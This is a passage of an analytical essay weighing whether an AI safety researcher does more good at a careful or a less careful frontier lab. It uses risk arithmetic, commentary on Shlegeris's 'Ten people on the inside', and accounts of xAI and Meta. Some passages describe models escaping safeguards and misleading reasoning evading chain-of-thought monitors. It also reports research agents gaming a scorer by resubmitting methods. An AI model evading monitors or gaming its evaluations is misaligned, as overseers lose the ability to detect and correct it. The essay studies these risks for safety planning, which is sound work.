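In an O-ring process, a single failed part ruins the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Security can work this way, because a lab may test and monitor its model perfectly and still lose control of it if somebody steals the weights. A Swiss-cheese process has several imperfect layers, like slices of cheese with holes in different places, and a problem causes harm only if it gets through all of them. Protection against misuse is closer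 to this. A person who wants help with a weapon has to get past the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers, then the staff who look for suspicious accounts.

Suppose safety at a lab is an O-ring process with four parts, all of which must hold: testing, security, monitoring, and managers who act on warnings. At a careful lab, security is 50% reliable and the other three parts are 95% reliable, so the chance that all four hold is 43%. A new employee who raises security to 95% raises that chance to 81%. At a less careful lab, all four parts are 50% reliable, so the chance is 6%, and the same improvement to security raises it to 12%. The increase is about seven times as large at the careful lab because the other three parts are more reliable there.

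The Swiss-cheese case instead favors the less careful lab. Suppose that each layer stops half of the failures that reach it. A careful lab with four layers lets through about 6% of failures, and a fifth layer reduces this to about 3%. A less careful lab with one layer lets through 50%, and a second layer reduces this to 25%. She therefore prevents eight times as many failures at the less careful lab. This assumes that the layers miss different things. If a lab's layers all depend on reading the model's written reasoning, a model that writes misleading reasoning could get past all of them, and another layer of the same sort would help little at either lab.

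Real labs are a mixture, but at almost every lab, managers' response to warnings behaves like an O-ring. Extra testers and monitors achieve very little where nobody with authority will delay a release, which is why r multiplies everything else in the model. The exceptions are safeguards that staff can run without asking anyone to change their plans, which are the kind Shlegeris had in mind for his ten people.

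### Risk from several labs

So far each lab has been considered separately, but a catastrophe at any one of them could be enough. Safety across the industry is therefore also an O-ring process, with labs as its parts. Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful lab has a 40% chance, and neither affects the other. The chance that neither causes one is 0.98 × 0.60, or 58.8%. If a safety employee cuts the careful lab's risk by one point, to 1%, this rises to 59.4%. If she cuts the less careful lab's risk by one point, to 39%, it rises to 59.8%. The gain is about 1.6 times as large at the less careful lab, because preventing a catastrophe at one lab only helps if the other lab doesn't cause one, and the careful lab rarely does.

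The arithmetic that favoured the careful lab also applies across the industry. Improving one part is worth more when the other parts are likely to hold. Inside a careless lab the other parts are weak, so fixing one does little. Across the industry, the less careful lab is itself the weak part, so improving it is worth more if the other labs are likely to hold.

Comparing equal points overstates the case for the careful lab, because one point is half of its risk but only a fortieth of the other lab's. If she could remove a tenth of the risk at either lab, the chance that neither fails would rise from 58.8% to 58.9% at the careful lab and to 62.7% at the less careful one. The simple model leaves this out because it counts only the share of a lab's risk that she removes, not the size of that risk. If the model included the risks of 2% and 40%, r at the less careful lab could fall to about 0.004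 before the careful lab became the better choice, which would nearly settle the matter in favor of the less careful lab.

But the case is this strong only if the careful lab is that safe, and many people who know the labs doubt it. If the careful lab's risk is 20%, the threshold for r is about 0.037, half what it was in the first calculation. The less careful lab's risk may also be high because its leaders reject the measures that would lower it. In that case, the high risk raises the value of working there but the leaders' resistance lowers it, so an applicant who assumes the lab is very dangerous should be careful not to assume that its leaders will take her advice.

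The two labs' failures are probably also connected, because if controlling very powerful AI turns out to be hard, it will be hard for everybody. In the extreme case, the careful lab fails only when the other one does too. The chance that neither fails is then 60%, and cutting the careful lab's risk doesn't change it, while cutting the less careful lab's risk by one percentage point still raises it by a full point. So a link between the failures strengthens the argument for joining the less careful lab, unless research at the careful lab reaches the other one, which is a separate way of having an effect.

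Both offers look worse when there are more labs. With a second less careful lab, also at 40%, the chance that none of the three fails is 35%, and each point of risk she removes raises that chance by 40% less than before. This may be why the reader who raised the O-ring question added that someone who thinks in these terms might be less excited about working at any frontier lab. Work that reduces the risk at all labs at once, such as regulation, doesn't have this weakness.

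### Where returns may not diminish

The argument for the smaller team assumes that the 201st person adds less than the sixth. There are two reasons to doubt it.

The reader who brought up the O-ring also thought there might be "compounding returns" from having many strong safety researchers in one place, where they can collaborate, learn from each other and give feedback. Even a small effect could matter. In the first example, the 201st employee adds about 0.0008 to g by her own work. The 200 people already there achieve 0.8 between them, so if she makes them just 0.1% more productive, she adds another 0.0008. This doubles her value from 0.00012 to 0.00024, above the 0.00016 for the less careful lab. At a lab with five safety staff, the same 0.1% would add almost nothing, because there is so little work for her to improve.

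Some safety researchers make their colleagues more productive, and others make them less so. A researcher who suggests the right experiment to a colleague once a month easily makes 200 people 0.1% more productive. One who needs a lot of supervision, or who competes with colleagues for computing time, slows them down. The returns to hiring diminish slowly if a lab's budget for experiments grows with its safety team, and quickly if a fixed budget has to be shared among more people. One reader guessed that Anthropic gave each of its safety researchers substantially more computing power than Google DeepMind did.

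The other reason is that a team may need a minimum size before it achieves anything. Three safety staff can't test each new model before release, monitor how people use the last one and answer engineers' questions whenever they arise. xAI may have been in this position. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X, the social network where Grok's image tools caused the scandal, struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns. This is only suggestive evidence, because xAI's tiny AI safety team was there to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and management had also ignored warnings about the images.

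A different curve can represent a safety team that needs a minimum size to be effective. If g(n) = n²/(n² + k²), again with k = 50, the first few people achieve very little. Each new person adds more than the last until roughly the thirtieth, and less after that. The sixth employee now adds about 0.004 to g, compared with 0.016 on the earlier curve. With the original p and r, she is worth about 0.00004 at the less careful lab and 0.00008 at the careful one, or twice as much. Nobody knows which curve is more accurate, and the answer probably differs between kinds of work. One good security engineer may fix a serious hole alone, while a programme of tests needs a team.

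Some commenters on *Ten people on the inside* doubted that ten people would get much done, though one of them made an exception for a really well-selected group. Someone who replied accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. So whether a lab has enough safety staff to get much done seems to depend on who they are as well as how many there are, and a lab could have ten and still fall short.

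If safety teams have a minimum effective size, each person adds more by joining with others. On the second curve, twenty people who join a lab with five safety staff add about 0.0095 each, more than twice what one person would add by joining alone. Someone with an offer from such a lab therefore has reason to ask whether it is filling one post or building a team, and who else has accepted.

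## Research done at one lab and used at others

A safety employee's research can reduce risk at labs other than her own if they use her results. Shlegeris calls this exportable research, and it is the best reason to choose the more careful lab.

When labs share their results, joining a smaller safety team loses its advantage. A better way to catch a model misleading its users helps everyone who works on deception, so returns diminish with the number of people working on it across the field. The sixth safety employee at a less careful lab therefore adds no more than the 201st at a careful one, and a researcher with offers from both should go where she would produce more. That will usually be the lab with better colleagues, more computing time and leaders who let her publish.

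### From an idea to another lab's model

A safety employee's research can fail at any of five steps before it makes another lab safer. She needs an idea, access to models and computing power, a result that holds up, permission to publish it, and someone at the other lab who uses it.

Labs aren't especially good at starting new lines of safety research. Bilal Chughtai, who wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* shortly before joining a frontier lab's safety team, thinks that most of the promising ones began elsewhere and that labs adopted them later. His most recent example is AI control, Redwood Research's work on using misaligned models safely. Most researchers inside a lab speed up a line of work that somebody else chose.

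Labs have the clearest advantage in access, but it matters more for some work than others. Chughtai mentions testing new models for dangerous capabilities, building models with a particular kind of misalignment in order to study it, and finding ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. Someone who can work with small public models needs a lab less. One reader of his post thought that lab infrastructure makes bigger experiments possible but small ones more annoying.

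A result from one lab's models may not hold for another's, especially if the second lab builds its models differently. Publishing takes effort even at a lab that approves of it, because the job of legal and communications staff is to prevent bad outcomes, and they gain little from a good paper.

In the last step, a stranger who works directly on the other lab's models has to read her paper, decide that it justifies changing what they do, and make the change.

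Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety researcher would produce half as much at a less careful lab as at a careful one. The careful lab would let her publish 80% of her results and the less careful one 30%, and other labs would use a fifth of whatever she published. If her full output at the careful lab counts as 1, other labs would use 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from the careful lab and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 from the less careful one, which is less than a fifth as much. The adoption rate doesn't affect this ratio because it is the same in both cases. But if other labs use almost none of her work, both numbers are close to zero, and she should choose based on what she can do for her own employer.

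### How much of her effect comes through research

Xu gave less weight to the bureaucracy at Google DeepMind because he doubted that most of a researcher's effect comes through her research. He gave no argument for that doubt, but one possible reason is that research has its effect through a long chain of steps, each of which can fail.

In the replies to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, the reader who guessed that Anthropic gave its safety researchers more computing power thought that differences in research productivity probably matter most, which favours Anthropic. Another reader defended Google DeepMind, arguing that alignment research is valuable wherever people do it, so its origin shouldn't count against it if it is published. Someone answered that research there might be fine, given enough freedom or a good mentor, but that Xu had asked where a researcher's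 presence would have good side effects.

If both labs would publish her work, she has one less reason to avoid Google DeepMind, but that isn't a reason to go there. The choice then depends on how much she would get done at each lab. The evidence that the labs differ in computing power is one reader's guess, and he said he wasn't sure of it. She could ask each team how much computing time its researchers get. A large gap would be a better reason to choose one lab over the other than anything in that thread.

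### Getting research into a less careful lab

Shlegeris's advice in *Ten people on the inside* depends on which lab has the strongest models. If an irresponsible company is clearly ahead, he thinks responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader can import over reducing the risk from their own models. If several companies are about level and some are irresponsible, he thinks concerned staff at the irresponsible ones should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and can leave public research to people at other companies.

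The researcher has offers from two labs whose models are about equally strong, so the second case applies to her. On Shlegeris's view, she should go to the more careful lab if she wants to do research for all labs to use, and to the less careful lab only if she is willing to spend her time on its safeguards.

He also expects most people who worry about misalignment to be outside the irresponsible company, and he wants them to help the ten insiders get more done. The insiders could use only some outside research, because they would have little computing power and no authority, and the company would drop any safeguard that made other people's work harder. A method that needs a tenth of a lab's computers would be useless to them, even if the research were excellent.

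One reader of his post was unsure how to weigh two problems. An irresponsible company might stop its own staff from looking for evidence of risk or publishing it, which is a reason to do the research at another lab. It might also distrust evidence from elsewhere, and so ignore the research unless some of its own employees repeat the experiment.

Chughtai's argument is a reason to work at the lab that will deploy the system that matters, whichever lab that is. Outside research can change that system only if people there read it and act on it. Insiders have managers whose job includes convincing the right people that their reports' work matters, though Chughtai warns that this doesn't always work. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, outside research also has less time to reach the people building it.

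This route is short only if people listen to the manager. At the lab with six safety staff, there may be nobody senior enough to make the case, and a good paper from a respected rival might then persuade the engineers more than a memo from a colleague they rarely see. Someone inside the lab would still have to install any monitoring system, though. Research that other labs can use is therefore more valuable when less careful labs employ at least a few people who can apply it, and those people achieve more when others do the research for them.

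### What has spread between labs

Safety frameworks are the clearest case. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy influenced OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which is a reasonable inference from their timing and similarity.

But frameworks are easy to copy. Each lab decides what its own framework promises, so the format can spread without the commitments. Weaker promises spread too, as when labs retreated from pledges to pause. A technical safeguard takes computing power and engineers' time, so labs would probably adopt one less readily than they adopted frameworks.

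Labs have also run their own tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its in-house misalignment tests on four OpenAI models in June and early July 2025. An AI agent played users and set up thousands of simulated situations, and the researchers compared the results with those for two of Anthropic's own models. They judged OpenAI's o3 to be as well aligned as their own models or better. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worse in several ways, and both often helped simulated users who asked for advice on attacks or drugs. OpenAI (2025) published the results of its tests on Anthropic's models on the same day that Anthropic published its findings.

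Each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publishing. But Anthropic's team couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and it avoided precise comparisons partly for that reason. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's results taught them about limitations in their own models, but they don't say that either company changed a model as a result. There was also some friction between the companies, as Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine.

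METR, an independent assessor, got more access than a rival lab did. From February to March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Companies may find it easier to give this access to an organisation that doesn't sell models. METR can also apply the same method at all four labs without any of them having to adopt it.

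Since then, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. The White House accord of September 2026 also commits its signatories to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It isn't legally binding, but its signatories include xAI, which took part in little of the earlier cooperation. The signatories later promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A researcher whose method became part of such a standard could affect a less careful lab without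 working there, if the standard required more than the lab already did.

### What labs keep to themselves

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, making certain papers wait six months and requiring researchers to get several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some of them said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weaker and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The claim about OpenAI's models, from Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, should worry a safety researcher most, since much of her job is to find weaknesses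 in models.

The rules didn't stop all safety research. A day after the Financial Times report, Google DeepMind released a paper urging long-term planning for the safety of AI that outperforms humans (Axios, *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). But a general paper like this does Google DeepMind little harm, and the company might be less willing to publish an unflattering result about its latest model.

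Google DeepMind's contracts have also barred staff from criticising the company, even after they leave. Employees were petitioning against this in November 2026, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google has started to drop the clause from new contracts but hasn't changed existing ones, and says it doesn't plan to enforce it against former staff. An applicant can check whether her contract still contains it.

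Anthropic withholds research as well. Bowman and colleagues wrote that companies like theirs don't publish much of their work on alignment testing, or publish it only after long delays. Chughtai found large differences between teams at the same lab. When he wrote, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, generally didn't discuss unpublished work or collaborate with outsiders, while its alignment science team did so more freely. For an applicant, what a team published in the past year is therefore a better guide than the lab's general policy.

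The labs guard the internal designs of their models most closely. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, but excluded model architectures because it thought the risk of leaks was too high. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes both arrangements.

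This secrecy affects research meant for use at other labs because some safety methods depend on a model's design. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper that called for preserving this ability, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing less of it down. If a lab adopted one, published methods that rely on written reasoning would work less well there, and researchers elsewhere might not know why.

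Balesni and Korbak had joined OpenAI by then, and Balesni proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. In the autumn OpenAI fired both of them and another safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to their safety concerns. The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping models open to monitoring needs "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They didn't make that commitment in the statement, but noted that OpenAI had released its monitorability tests for others to use.

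Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. If he is right, the firings will slow the spread of research, whatever the reason for them, because researchers learn a lot about each other's methods in conversation long before they publish.

### Research done by AI agents

The case for the careful lab assumes that a shortage of skilled people limits research, but AI agents may be changing that. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that make other models better behaved. It covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

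For each failure, one set of agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and the overall score was zero if the method failed to improve the model on any one benchmark. The experimenters threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, to check that a fix worked beyond the tests the agents were trying to pass.

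On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The small models came from other developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, so the study is good evidence that a fix found at one lab can work on another lab's models, though it doesn't show whether any of those companies have used the fixes.

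Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The experimenters carried out these ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

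The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, though the agents could, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it because scores vary by chance, and that researchers at frontier labs might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The size of the lead also depends on the comparison. In Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals, but the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one.

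The agents also relied heavily on published human work. For flattery, 98% of their methods built on one technique published by Google researchers. When the experimenters removed the literature survey in one trial, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run isn't strong evidence. If agents turn published ideas into working fixes this quickly, withholding a paper is a bigger loss than it used to be.

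The fixes are becoming cheap to use. Chen and colleagues put model charges at about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of renting graphics processors. Anthropic has released the software publicly. It had already released another agent for similar work, which *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced in March. Even six safety staff at a less careful lab could run these tools if their managers gave them the computers and access to the models.

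That access doesn't transfer to other labs. In a further experiment, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on that data brought the early version to 65% on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Only people inside Anthropic could have done this, because nobody else had the early version. At a less careful lab, too, somebody on the staff would have to run the agents on the lab's unreleased models and persuade the lab to keep the changes.

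The agents help less with problems that nobody knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. Automated research could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A lab that used the research would take on its mistakes and the false confidence too. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to this kind of work. Even on measurable tasks, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

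Automation weakens the argument for joining a large safety team to fix well-understood failures, because agents can now do much of that work and a small team can use the results. Someone who wants to work on harder problems still has good reason to prefer the careful lab, where colleagues could spot her subtle errors. The researcher with two offers is somewhere in between. She works on detecting when models mislead people, and the agents could fix deception only because somebody had already built tests for it. If she develops better tests and is free to publish them, agents at any lab can train models against them, so her work is well suited to use at other labs.

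## Being one of a few safety staff at a less careful lab

The case for joining the smaller safety team depends on its members being able to get something done in a company that mostly ignores them. Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* describes what they might do there. Commenters disputed a good deal of it, some drawing on experience at Google and OpenAI. Events at xAI and Meta have since provided two partial tests.

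### What ten people could try to do

Shlegeris worked out many of the ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood Research. A very cautious company would keep the chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use below 1%, and below 5% even if the systems were trying fairly hard to get past the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that competition will let companies hold to that. The company in his scenario is rushed, bad at putting safeguards in place and unwilling to spend much effort on them. Ten of its employees take misalignment seriously, but its leaders don't, though they sometimes talk about AI risk. The leaders may take scheming, where a model hides its real aims from its developers, least seriously.

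He thinks safety staff could easily end up with no more support than this if very powerful AI arrives soon, whether the careless company is ahead of everyone or level with several others. He also worries that other researchers plan too much for the comfortable case where a responsible company has a large lead.

The ten would have the same aims as safety staff anywhere:

- gather concrete evidence of risk, so that more people in the company want to do something about it;
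- put safeguards in place that make it less likely that the AI escapes or causes some other serious problem;
- do alignment research, with the goal of producing a model that people can be as comfortable as possible deferring to.

Shlegeris works mainly on safeguards and discusses them most. He imagines that the company, like many start-ups, lets people do things without asking much permission. That gives the ten safety staff some freedom, but they have little standing and must be careful. They keep their jobs because leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them.

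So whatever the ten safety staff do has to cost the company little and demand almost nothing of anyone else. If a safeguard gets in the way of another team's work, the company will remove it. The ten can build something as complicated as they like, as long as they do all the complicated parts themselves.

These limits affect the three aims differently. Alignment research on large models mostly needs computing power, and safeguards mostly need other teams to cooperate. The ten can gather evidence of risk with few resources and without interrupting anybody, but the evidence is meant to change what the company does, so this is probably the aim most likely to make managers want them gone. One reader suggested combining it with whistleblowing or anonymous leaks, which would get around managers who ignore the evidence but would also give them a reason to fire anyone they suspected. Another thought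 that if the situation made even safeguards and alignment research too ambitious, the ten could at least try to prevent the very worst outcomes.

### How much computing power they would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines that the ten have 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter, who had persuaded him to raise the figure, reasoned that ten people out of about a thousand researchers would naively get 1%. They might get somewhat more because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable and would have other uses, such as training a model to give better forecasts or advice.

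Rohin, a commenter drawing on his experience at Google, also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually good group. He reasoned that the ten wouldn't be training the company's main models, which use most of the computing power. He also thought their work must be less useful to the company than what other researchers do, since otherwise somebody would already be doing it.

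Another commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's promise to its team on controlling very powerful AI. OpenAI had offered the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That is about 5% of a fixed amount each year, so 3% of the company's total supply would have been more once that supply had grown by more than two-thirds. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise, although it said it cared about the problem. A careless company would be unlikely to give more to people working on a problem it doesn't care about.

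The low estimate therefore seems more realistic, but the choice between the estimates matters less than it may appear. Rohin himself thought that people could do useful safety work with 0.3% of a lab's processors, which would be 300 at a lab with 100,000. The AI agents that found fixes for ten known failures in August 2026 trained each small test model on one processor for about half an hour, so a team with 300 could run thousands of such tests a day. It probably couldn't retrain the company's largest model, so a budget this size limits alignment research much more than the search for evidence.

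### Whether any useful safeguard leaves colleagues alone

Rohin's main objection was to the second limit. He wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder. A large company's systems are complicated and have to satisfy many constraints, and even finding out how they work means bothering the people who built them. Another commenter agreed, adding that people at a company like this move on once something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

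One reply was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with models used inside the company. Rohin partly agreed, and could imagine the ten monitoring internal use because this would make only a few people's work a little harder. The ten could also make the monitoring more welcome by producing analyses the company wanted. Another reader suggested choosing safeguards that improve the product, such as catching users who trick a model into breaking its rules.

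By the end, both sides accepted that a few safeguards are possible. The easiest ones to get accepted tend to be those the company would have wanted even without a safety employee. If customers complain when a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, the product team will probably fix it eventually, and a safety employee only makes the fix happen sooner. She would add the most by getting the company to accept safeguards that it doesn't want but can tolerate.

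One commenter listed further ways in which a company could block even cheap measures:

- It might restrict information to particular teams. The ten then couldn't check risky projects themselves and would have to persuade somebody on each project to do it.
- It might learn that people who worry about misalignment cause constant problems, and stop hiring them.
- AI might do so much of the work that a small trusted group could run the most important project in secret, without the ten.

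Rohin thought a safety team can miss out on information without anyone deciding to withhold it, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless it works hard to prevent that. He would bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would say so about their own companies. If he's right, a small safety team is better off at a young company with a few hundred staff than at a large one.

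The second possibility gives each of the ten a reason to consider how their behavior will affect safety staff hired later. A safety employee who blocks a launch by protesting loudly might win once and leave the company determined never to hire anyone like her again. But someone who avoids every conflict so that the company will keep hiring safety staff won't achieve much either, and nobody has a good rule for deciding which conflicts are worth having.

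A commenter named Zac thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of such staff. Rohin agreed. He thought a really well-selected group of ten might do something, but expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and asked why the scenario should assume the better group. Even the person who replied to him accepted that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Ten excellent researchers add little to a lab if none of them can get help from engineers on other teams.

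### Staying or leaving

One reader asked whether this implied that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. Shlegeris said he had talked to many people who had left leading companies because they found them too careless. Most weren't protesting, but had found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff.

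He exempts Anthropic because many people there would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway. The advice that current employees stay is therefore based on diminishing returns, not company loyalty. It weakens as the safety team grows, because each person then makes less difference.

Zac replied that hardly any of the people who had quit did so in protest, and that none of those few had seen staying as viable. Another commenter doubted this, saying that staying did look viable for someone willing to put up with a fairly unpleasant workplace and concentrate on safeguards, including preparing now for ones the company would need later. Both could be right, because they had different jobs in mind. Someone who mainly wants to do research will find it impossible at a careless lab, but someone content to install and maintain safeguards may find plenty to do.

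Another objection was that the people who left knew far more about their own companies than Shlegeris did, so if they concluded that they couldn't make the models safer, their leaving is evidence against his argument. It is some evidence, but most of them were comparing research jobs, and few can have worked only on safeguards for long enough to learn how that goes. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026 after more than three years, came closer to addressing Shlegeris's question. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the speed of work there made this next to impossible. But he was trying to change how the whole company thought, which is much harder than running a safeguard that nobody notices.

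### xAI

xAI is the closest real match to the company in the scenario, except that for most of 2025 its AI safety team had two or three people instead of ten. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and has changed its name twice since, to SpaceXAI and then in October to SpaceXSI, as reported in *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026), a Russian news item.

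*Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that xAI lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers in the first weeks of 2026. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, announced on 10 February that he was leaving. Former staff then talked to the news site The Verge. One of them, who was anonymous, is the source of the much-repeated description of safety as "a dead org at xAI", and also said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that the same person claimed Musk was deliberately making the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship, and that another former employee also complained of missing safety standards.

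Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to make the company faster. On safety, he said that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without a large separate safety department, according to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news page. He has a point, since a safety department that nobody listens to achieves little, and Anthropic also says that safety work runs through all its key teams. But a car company can learn from crashes one at a time and fix its mistakes. A lab that waits for failures to show how its model might help someone make a biological weapon could learn too late, so it needs someone to look for such risks beforehand, which engineers with a launch date rarely do.

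SpaceX's safety record is also less reassuring than Musk suggests. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* notes that in 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among SpaceX's workers, which some employees blamed on a lax safety culture. This is evidence about worker safety rather than rocket safety, and SpaceX has defended its record.

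### Devin Kim's account

The most detailed description of being one of a few safety staff at a less careful lab comes from Devin Kim's lawsuit. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in a California court on 9 June 2026, contains only his side.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. Before joining, he asked to talk about safety with Guodong Zhang, a co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, and those conversations helped him decide. He built the software that the company used to collect training data, and later a tool that its researchers used every day to study their experiments. In December 2024 xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to Ba. By his own account, then, he had far more standing than Shlegeris expects the ten to have.

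In December 2024, Kim told Ba and Hendrycks that safety had too few resources. In January and July 2025, he warned that Grok, the company's chatbot, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He proposed stronger tests and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Kim alleges that when he and others raised such concerns, Ba told them that "AI safety is useless", and that Ba had earlier said AI "will kill us all anyway". In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, Kim moved to the safety team full-time.

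Kim studied Grok's political and racial bias there, with the support of a research manager and of Hendrycks. In August he sent a report on it to the legal department, and on Friday 12 September he briefed Musk. Ba fired him on Monday 15 September, saying that the project was "not working out". Kim had been due to demonstrate the results to the leadership a few days later. He says that Hendrycks objected by phone during the meeting where he was fired, and that he himself wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no answer. He also alleges that most of the safety team left afterwards, though the team was so small that this might mean two people.

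Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, and claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He wants a jury trial. xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately answer The Spokesman-Review's requests for comment, and no reply in court, ruling or settlement has been made public since. Kim filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could do the most harm. Hendrycks, the witness most likely to support him, directs the Center for AI Safety, which had named Kim as its president the week before. The timing and Hendrycks's connection to Kim don't make Kim's account false, but a jury would want to hear Ba's version.

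If the account is accurate, Kim lost his job while gathering evidence and taking it to the person above his boss, not over a safeguard that got in other teams' way. What he did took almost no computing power or colleagues' time. The subject, racial bias, may have made things worse, because Musk has said he wants Grok to reject anything he considers "woke". But Kim alleges that Ba also dismissed a warning that Grok might help somebody develop anthrax.

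The case also bears on how an applicant should judge a lab's leaders. Kim says that Musk expected proper testing and that Ba ignored his directives, but the former staff who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk. These accounts don't quite contradict each other, because Musk might want tests for weapons and also want a chatbot that says offensive things. Kim's lawyers also have a reason to present their client as carrying out Musk's wishes. If Ba was the main obstacle, safety at xAI should have improved after he left, but five months later, in July, the Future of Life Institute still saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. That counts against this explanation, although a rebuilt team might not yet have been visible from outside. Musk said in March that he was rebuilding the whole company "from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder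 Departs* (2026). Zhang, one of the two people who had answered Kim's questions about safety, left at the same time.

Kim asked an adviser and a co-founder about safety before he joined, as careful applicants are told to do, but eight months later he was working for somebody else.

### Meta and the Virtue AI team

Meta tried hiring a whole safety team at once, which should avoid some of the problems of being alone. In June 2026 its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired the three founders of the start-up Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and some of their staff. Virtue AI made tools that test companies' AI products for weaknesses and restrict what those products do in use. It had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government's standards institute.

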